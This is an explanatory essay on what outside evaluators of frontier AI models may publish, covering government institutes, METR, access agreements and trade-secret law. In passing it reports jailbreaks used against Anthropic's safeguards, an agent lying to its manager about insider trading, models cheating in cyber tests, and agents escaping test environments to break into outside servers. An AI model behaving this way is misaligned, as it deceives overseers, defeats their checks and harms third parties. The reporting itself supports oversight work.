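# What public evaluators should be allowed to publish about privately owned AI models

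## Who tests frontier models before release, and what they have published

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few private companies build and own nearly all of them. Before releasing a new model, these developers often let outside organisations test it, mostly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The testers work under agreements with the developer that can limit what they disclose afterwards, so the public often learns little more than that a government has tested a model. People disagree about how much testers should be free to publish about a model that somebody else owns.

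The main argument for testing before release is that the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the launch. After release, anyone with an account may already have misused the model, and if people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can take them back. Developers run their own tests, but they have a financial interest in the launch, which is a good reason to have outsiders test the model too. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that US government testers working with the developer Anthropic got past its safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text, and that Anthropic then fixed the vulnerabilities.

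Testing before release depends on the developer's consent. An unreleased model is kept on the company's own servers, so outsiders can't buy or download it, and developers in both Britain and the United States provide access voluntarily. Good tests also need more than early access. According to CAISI, the American government's testing centre, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

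### The evaluators

A public evaluator is a state body, or an independent organisation with a public mission, that tests models it does not own and reports its findings outside the company that developed the models. A contractor that reports only to the developer does not count as a public evaluator.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first state body of this kind. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. It is a publicly funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute called itself "a secondary check" and said that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions and did not aim to certify any system as safe.

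Its American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its work. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

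CAISI is the weaker of the two institutions. SecureWorld notes that it has no permanent legal standing. The White House forced out one director in April 2026 after four days, and his successor resigned within months. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, yet it spends much less than Britain on testing their models.

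Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, are often mentioned alongside the state bodies. METR, formerly ARC Evals, is an American nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It measures how far AI systems can get with long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, started in London in 2023 as a project under an American charity, Rethink Priorities. Both supplied demonstrations for the 2023 summit. In Apollo's demonstration, an AI agent managing a fictional company's share portfolio received an insider tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about the trade. Neither organisation has official powers, but their terms with developers are better documented than those of the two governments.

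### Six levels of disclosure

Arguments about whether evaluators should "publish their results" often go wrong early because the phrase covers several different things. In an invented example, a company is about to release a model called Larch, and a government institute spends two weeks testing how much Larch would help someone attack a computer network. The institute could publish any of the following.

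1. That a test took place. The institute tested Larch for cyber capabilities in March. A reader learns that somebody looked, and nothing about what they saw.
2. The test's terms and limits. The testers had ten working days with a near-final version, safeguards off, and could not see the model's intermediate reasoning. The company read the report in draft. A reader can now judge how hard the institute was able to look.
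3. The method. The testers set Larch 40 hacking exercises and then gave it ten attempts at breaking into a simulated office network, with a fixed computing budget for each attempt. Another evaluator could say whether this was a sensible test.
4. The conclusion. Larch would be of real use to a novice attacker but cannot reliably break into a defended network by itself. A minister or a hospital's head of security can act on this, though they have to take it on trust.
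5. The scores. Larch solved 31 of the 40 exercises and got through the network in two attempts out of ten. The best earlier model managed 22 and none. Readers can now compare models, and they can also disagree with the institute, since two in ten may look like plenty to a bank.
6. The underlying evidence. This means the exercises themselves, the exact instructions to Larch and full logs of what it did. Outsiders can check the scores for themselves. Unfortunately the same files may hold a worked example of an attack, and a developer could train its next model on the exam.

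The order runs roughly from least to most revealing, but an evaluator can skip steps, for instance by publishing a conclusion while withholding the method. Larch's 31 out of 40 means little without the computing budget, because a model solves more when it has a larger budget. When AISI raised the usual caps in 2026, both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed. A score can also be wrong in ways that can be detected only from the logs. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

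Evaluators also choose separately whether readers can tell which model a finding belongs to. Suppose the institute tests Larch with two rivals, which solve 20 and 21 of the exercises, and publishes only the average for "three leading models", which is 24 out of 40, or 60%. This is an accurate score at the fifth level, but nobody outside could work out from it that one of the models solved more than three quarters of the exercises, or that this model was Larch.

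### The British record

In its 2024 statement of approach, AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. This policy held back much of the third level from the outset and left AISI to decide case by case on the fourth and fifth.

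The first technical results followed in May 2024, from tests AISI had run the month before on publicly available models that it did not name. The tests showed that even basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) could defeat the safeguards of leading models. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair also confirmed that it had by then tested a frontier model before deployment, but again did not name the model, so these disclosures barely reached the first level.

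The practice became more open in late 2024, when AISI and the US institute jointly tested two models before release and published a report naming each one. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November and the one on OpenAI's o1 in December. The two governments have not published a joint report on an American model since.

AISI has gone on naming models by itself, though not often. These are its named reports on leading American models that either certainly or possibly rest on testing before release, together with the two joint ones:

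| Published | Evaluator | Model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AISI and US institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Tested before release |
| December 2024 | AISI and US institute | o1 | Tested before release |
| November 2025 | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Tested a pre-release snapshot |
| April 2026 | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Published before general release |
| Spring 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.5 | Not marked as pre-release |
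| September 2026 | AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Not marked as pre-release |

AISI labels only one of its results from 2025 and 2026 as pre-release, the study of how a snapshot of Opus 4.5 behaved in alignment tests. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview is arguably a second. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected companies and organisations. Within about two weeks, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step up over earlier frontier models. The public version came out in June, so people could read a government's assessment of a named model about two months before they could use it. That is about as close as either state body has recently come to "pre-deployment testing" in the sense the phrase suggests. It is unclear whether the other two reports qualify.

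Even the generous count of four is small compared with the amount of testing. A minister said in a written answer on 3 December 2026 that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Some of its findings appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their own models, but the developer chooses what to quote.

AISI has released much of the rest in pooled form. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 combined two years of testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented it as the institute's first public overview. In a May 2026 post, AISI disclosed an internal estimate from February of how quickly AI models were moving on to longer cyber tasks. It put the doubling time for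 task length at 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In November 2025 AISI had estimated eight months. Pooled results work well for some purposes. For example, a government planning its cyber defences needs a figure like this more than a ranking of models. But AISI took three months to publish the estimate, which is a long delay when capabilities are growing that quickly.

Pooled results are less useful to a reader who wants to know about a particular company. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two state bodies tested a newly released Chinese model against American ones. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%. The results don't name the American models, so their average doesn't help a reader who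 is choosing between them or is worried about one in particular.

### The American record

According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered testing before release and allowed for work in classified settings. In the same announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. It did not specify how many took place before release, and the agreements also provide for testing afterwards.

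CAISI appears to have published no named pre-deployment results in 2025 or 2026. The last one in NIST's list of the centre's work is the o1 report of December 2024. Everything on a named model since then concerns Chinese systems, nearly all of them already released. Comparing this record with the centre's 40 evaluations is somewhat unfair, because some of the 40 must be of those same Chinese models and others may have fed into developers' system cards. Even so, Americans could not learn from the government what it had found in unreleased American models.

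On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with any model that crosses a classified threshold, before selected partners receive it. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Later that month, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

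It is unclear how much the pause changed. ABC News said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list includes assessments of Chinese models that came out after June, one of them on a model released in mid-August. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes the narrower claim that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. When the pause began, CAISI had published no named results on unreleased American models for about eighteen months, so the pause did not interrupt a current practice.

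The loss is clearer at the second and third levels, the terms and the method. In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents.

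## What access agreements let evaluators say

METR has said that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to report what it found. Before 2026, at least some of its agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By October 2026, Anthropic had agreed that it could not block METR's reports. Other evaluators have weaker terms, and a reader who doesn't know the terms behind a report can't tell why it leaves something out.

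An access agreement is a contract that lets an evaluator use a developer's unreleased model or read its internal documents, in exchange for limits on what the evaluator does with the information. No standards yet exist for what an evaluator inside a company should see or how it should report, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) when it hired Accenture for this work. Each evaluator therefore negotiates terms with each developer.

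### The clauses that matter

The definition of confidential information usually matters most, because the other clauses refer back to it. A narrow definition lists categories such as customer data, while a broad one covers all non-public information, which for an unreleased model means nearly everything. Suppose the government institute had signed a broad definition before it tested Larch, the invented model from the previous section. Larch's existence would be confidential, so the institute would need the company's consent even to disclose that a test took place. It would also need consent to publish the terms of the test, the conclusion and arguably the score of 31 out of 40, although its own staff produced that score using their own exercises. The institute could still describe its method, as long as it didn't mention Larch.

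METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes internal rules with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename for the model.

A broad definition of confidential information also covers evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026) that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, competitors would want to know how much a company's models speed up its own research, but this is also evidence about how quickly the risks are growing.

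An approval right lets a developer block the publication of a report or a finding. The developer can withhold the conclusion, the scores and the evidence, and if the agreement also makes the test confidential, the public never learns that the model was tested. Even if the developer never uses this power, evaluators who know that the company must sign off will write with that in mind, and readers can't see what they left out.

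A redaction right is milder, since the developer can remove specified information but the report is still published. The developer is most likely to remove the scores and underlying evidence, which usually leaves the conclusion in place but with less to support it. If the company behind Larch removed the scores, the number of attempts and the description of the simulated network, readers would still learn that Larch would help a novice attacker, but they would have to take the institute's word for it. If the agreement defines confidential information broadly enough, the developer could remove the conclusion too, and the redaction right would work much like an approval right.

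Evaluators can partly make up for withholding material from readers by marking which of their conclusions rest on it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version lacks. METR tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

Review periods give the developer time to read a draft before publication. They are useful even to an evaluator that wants full independence, because the developer may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker. But a long delay makes the report's conclusion and scores less useful, even if nothing is removed. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best models can handle tasks about 55% longer after a three-month delay. A report published after the model's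 release also comes too late to affect the launch. A developer that can repeatedly ask for more time has something close to a right to approve publication.

An evaluator benefits from the right to issue a redaction notice, which helps readers decide how far to trust a conclusion when they can't see the evidence. The notice belongs with the test's terms and limits. Its usefulness depends on what the evaluator may include. The most limited clauses let the evaluator say only that the developer removed something. Better ones also let it say whether its findings depend on the missing material, and the most generous let it say whether it thinks the removal was justified. The evaluator can say all of this without revealing the secret, so it is hard to see a good commercial reason for refusing.

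Some agreements let a developer withdraw from an evaluation without public notice. This can prevent disclosure at all six levels, because the evaluator can't publish its findings about the company or even mention that the company took part. The company with the worst results has the most reason to withdraw, so a study of several companies may make the industry look safer than the evaluators found it. A redaction notice would not reveal the problem if it covered only the companies that stayed.

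Finally, developers may want to restrict where evaluation staff can work. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October 2026 included banning evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked. A stricter clause could also keep evaluators from moving to a competitor afterwards. Such limits don't formally change what evaluators may disclose, but they make it harder to compare companies, since nobody on the evaluation team has recently worked inside both. They are also harder on small organisations such as METR, which lists about 25 technical staff on its website and now has six employees working inside Anthropic. Observers could also affect the evidence, because an employee may be less frank about a safety problem with a colleague listening.

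### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's early 2026 pilot shows how several of these clauses work in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four.

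No company had the right to approve that public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish and told them this was a notice, not a request for approval. It made small corrections in response and added some information.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The companies' control over the evidence didn't prevent METR from reaching this unflattering conclusion. But the conclusion covers all four companies together, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them, which makes the report much less useful to anyone worried about one company in particular.

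The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR has been unusually candid about how it handled their requests. It set a relatively high bar for pushing back. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not always note this in the report. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies. It takes no money from them but accepts a lot of free use of their models, so it depends on them mostly for access and can have good reason to be tactful even without their funding.

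METR's redaction notice stated that, except where the report explicitly said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it described as subjective. The notice therefore doesn't show how much the companies removed, though a casual reader could take it to mean very little. Even a count of the redactions would have told readers more, probably without revealing anything of commercial value.

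Any of the companies could also have left silently until it approved the release of some of its information. The report names four participants, but the public would presumably still have seen a report on four if a fifth company had joined and then left. METR stands by its conclusions, but it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

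### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". By then both companies were planning for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with close to an employee's access and so can learn much more than someone who only tests a model.

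On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

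Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

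Neither reply really contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it held an approval right over some evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise in September. Its explanation has some merit, because a firm new to these models could easily misread a result. But METR's pilot suggests a better solution, which is to give the company a week to comment on a draft. The company can then point out errors without having the power to stop publication. In its reply, OpenAI left open what it counts as confidential. The case against the companies is also limited, because Reuters relied on unnamed sources and what a company asks for during negotiations is weak evidence of the terms it eventually accepts.

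Anthropic announced its terms for METR two days after the Reuters story. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) commits the company to giving a METR team employee-like access and says the team will publish its own risk assessments. The team has company equipment and office space and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organizations defined in advance. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal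 the removed information.

These narrow categories don't apply to everything METR publishes about Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out three weeks later, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The work may have begun under an older agreement. Anthropic also redacted METR's companion report on AI research at the company. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), later defended this to a parliamentary committee, arguing that the information could accelerate other developers.

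On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI said that the assessors would publish independently, each within an agreed scope, and that it could redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the embedded evaluators with employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. The difference also matters for publication, because an assessor that can look only at the questions in its scope may never come across the finding the public most needs, even if it is free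 to publish.

| Arrangement | Can the developer block the report? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | No, but a company could leave silently before approving any of its information | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | No | Information in narrow categories, defined in advance | METR can describe them and say whether they were justified |
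| Anthropic and newer evaluators, October 2026 | Yes, while the evaluator learns how its models work | Potentially anything, since it signs off the report | Unclear |
| OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information | In October, OpenAI said evaluators could disclose large cuts |

On paper, METR's October terms with Anthropic are the strongest of the four. The evaluator can publish its conclusion even if the company dislikes it, and can tell readers when it thinks the company has removed too much. OpenAI's terms could be nearly as strong or much weaker, depending on how broadly OpenAI defines confidential information and whether an assessor can refuse a request to delay publication.

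### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's rules for its own employees also affect what an evaluator learns. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 1 October 2026).

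The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

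OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

This evidence does not establish that OpenAI fired three people for leaking to METR. Korbak has linked his own dismissal to METR, but the letter's account of Balesni's work concerns other companies, and OpenAI's statement did not identify who received the information. The two sides may agree on most of what happened. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages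 to judge.

Whoever is right, the case could affect what employees tell evaluators. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open discussion of safety inside the company. An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if employees think they could be fired for talking to the evaluator. Under its terms for METR, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, Сизов reported. A similar rule at OpenAI would at least have made it clearer what Korbak could tell METR.

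### The agreements that governments have signed

The terms for state evaluators are harder to determine. CAISI's agreements with five developers are voluntary, and AISI restricts the proprietary information it publishes. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 show that, at least in late 2024, the two institutes could publish findings on a named American model when the developer was willing.

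When a developer is unwilling, the main open questions are whether it can veto a government's report, how it defines confidential information, and whether an institute may announce that the company has withdrawn. Developers seem able to decline a test altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. The two still work together, and White told the committee in December that Anthropic looked forward to continuing.

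Developers also keep some discretion over the government findings in their system cards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported the findings of the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs "where possible and relevant". OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams as using their own methods to reach a claim or assessment, but a team can choose its own methods without having any right to publish the result.

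State evaluators also answer to their own governments. By November 2026, CAISI staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An agreement as generous as METR's would not have protected CAISI from the reported pause on its public reports in June, because the order came from the government, not a developer. This makes it hard to tell why state evaluators withhold information. For example, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models without naming the American ones. A contract may have required this, or the two institutes may have wanted to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they hope to test next.

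## The view that the developer should decide what stays confidential

On this view, the limits in access agreements make thorough testing possible. The developer owns the model, is harmed if a secret gets out, and knows better than any outsider what a competitor could do with a given detail, so it should have the final say over what evaluators disclose. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly defends the extreme version, since both have promised evaluators some editorial freedom. But both have kept considerable control over what counts as confidential. Even under METR's comparatively strong terms, EconoTimes reports, Anthropic decides whether information belongs to the categories it can remove.

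### The developers' reasons

In October 2026, Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The commercially sensitive material includes information about training or compute (the amount of computation that goes into a model). Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

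Much of the case for this view is that confidentiality makes companies more candid with evaluators. Companies grant access voluntarily, and the most useful material is often what they would least like to see made public. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. People are less likely to speak freely about a failure they only partly understand if their words may be published. Without confidentiality, evaluators may therefore see less, which would make their published conclusions less useful.

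In June 2026, OpenAI openly traded access to a model for the right to approve what an evaluator published about it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Because it had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post.

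Another reason is that disclosure would help rivals, since copying a better training method costs much less than developing one. Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented model, had found a way to train it with half the usual compute. Even without knowing the method, competitors could infer from the total compute that a more efficient one exists and roughly how much they could gain by looking for it. This argument doesn't have to rest on protecting profits. If AI is already advancing too fast, spreading the best methods makes the problem worse and helps careless developers as well as careful ones. Anthropic relied on this argument when it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describing the cuts as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

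These arguments show that some information should stay confidential, but not that the developer should choose which. The best argument for letting the developer choose is that it has a much better idea than an evaluator of what its rivals don't know. A detail that looks harmless to an evaluator may fill a gap for a competitor that already knows the size of the company's data centres and the dates of its training runs. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to details that would help someone attack the model, although a government with good intelligence may know more about those than the company does.

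### The evaluators' own security

Developers also have some reason to worry that secrets they share with evaluators will leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March, a fault in an AI-written app exposed a researcher's machine to the internet, and attackers took a key that gave access to public models. They used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use so much computing and produce so many errors. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. METR had accidentally exposed a database meant only for non-sensitive results, which also contained some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired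 a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

Other problems have involved the models under test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own cyber tests, where testers had deliberately given it internet access.

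None of this involved an evaluator publishing too much. A developer could reasonably conclude that evaluators should store fewer secrets on their own machines, but the right to approve their reports would not stop a hacker. Having evaluators work on the company's premises helps more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment and for cooling-off periods, which address theft and staff moving to rivals more directly than control over publication would.

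Evaluators also guard against careless talk. METR tells its staff not to make comments about developers based on non-public information, and warns them that even confirming that METR lacks access to a model can reveal information. It keeps a log of slips and near misses.

### What counts as a trade secret

Companies sometimes use "trade secret" for anything they would prefer not to disclose. The legal term is narrower, though still broad. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in US federal courts when someone wrongly takes, uses or discloses its secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) starts with almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information, in any form. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, separates the rest of the test into three elements, all of which the information must meet:

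1. It is actually secret. People who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
2. Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Because of the first two elements, a developer's lawyers insist on a confidentiality agreement even with an evaluator they trust. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right. Suppose Larch's maker explains its training method to a nonprofit that hasn't agreed to keep it confidential. The nonprofit may be free to repeat it. If a rival later steals the method and the company sues, the rival can argue that the company failed to take reasonable measures to keep it secret. If the court agrees, the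 company loses its protection against everybody.

This is a good reason to have an agreement, but the agreement only needs to cover the secret. The definition doesn't require a company to control an evaluator's conclusions or to stop the evaluator from disclosing that a test took place.

### Four pieces of information from one test

The test gives different results for different kinds of information an institute might learn about Larch. Suppose the company has told the testers how much compute it used and how it trained the model, and the testers have found that Larch stops refusing dangerous requests if the user splits them across several messages.

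The company has a weak claim that the score of 31 out of 40 is a trade secret. The institute wrote the exercises and ran them, so it isn't clear that the company owns the result. The score might help a rival time a launch, but it wouldn't show the rival how to build a better model. Once Larch is on sale, anyone with an account can run similar tests, and the act allows people to learn a secret by reverse engineering. The company has a somewhat better claim to a score from a version without safeguards, because customers can't repeat that test. It could also argue that a bad score is valuable as a secret because customers would pay less if they knew. A court might be reluctant to accept this, since secrecy would keep customers uninformed rather than protect a technical lead over competitors.

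Total training compute is a much better candidate. If the company has restricted the figure to a few employees and bound them to secrecy, it probably meets all three elements. Outsiders may estimate it from chip purchases and electricity use, but a rough estimate doesn't make the true figure readily ascertainable. The figure is valuable because rivals could combine it with the score to work out how efficiently the company trains. The company would lose much less if the institute said only that Larch's compute exceeded a threshold.

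The training method is the clearest trade secret of the four. Customers can't discover it by using Larch, and a competitor might save months by copying it. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts an employee has memorised can also qualify, so an employee can take a trade secret without taking any documents. The protection can end at any time, for example if another company works out the method independently and publishes it.

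The weakness in the safeguard only partly fits the definition. A lawyer could argue that it qualifies because it is secret for now and an attacker could profit from it. But it gives the company no advantage over its competitors, and any customer might find it by accident. The better reason to withhold it is that people could use it to do harm, and that reason mostly disappears once the company has fixed the problem.

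Trade secret law therefore supports developers quite strongly on compute and training methods, the two examples Anthropic gave, but much less on the results of an evaluator's own tests. Developers who control those results usually do so through a contract that defines confidential information more broadly than the law defines a trade secret.

### The law that binds government testers

Government evaluators face legal limits even if they have not signed a confidentiality agreement. In the US, federal employees are subject to the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. An official who discloses a company's trade secrets or certain other confidential business information without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Prosecutions are rare, but a CAISI scientist who is unsure whether the act covers a finding has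 little to gain by publishing it. The act allows disclosures that another law authorises, so Congress could pass a law permitting evaluators to publish.

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and any privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person. Until 2019, courts generally asked whether releasing information that a company had been required to submit would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much individual shops received from the food stamp programme. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives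 it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

A developer can meet that standard easily. If Larch's maker gives CAISI its compute figure and CAISI promises to keep it private, the company doesn't have to show that a rival would gain anything. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, unless another law prohibits its release, but courts have disagreed about how much this adds. Courts have tended to read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least the information that falls under Exemption 4, so *Argus Leader* may have widened what officials are forbidden to disclose as well as what they can withhold.

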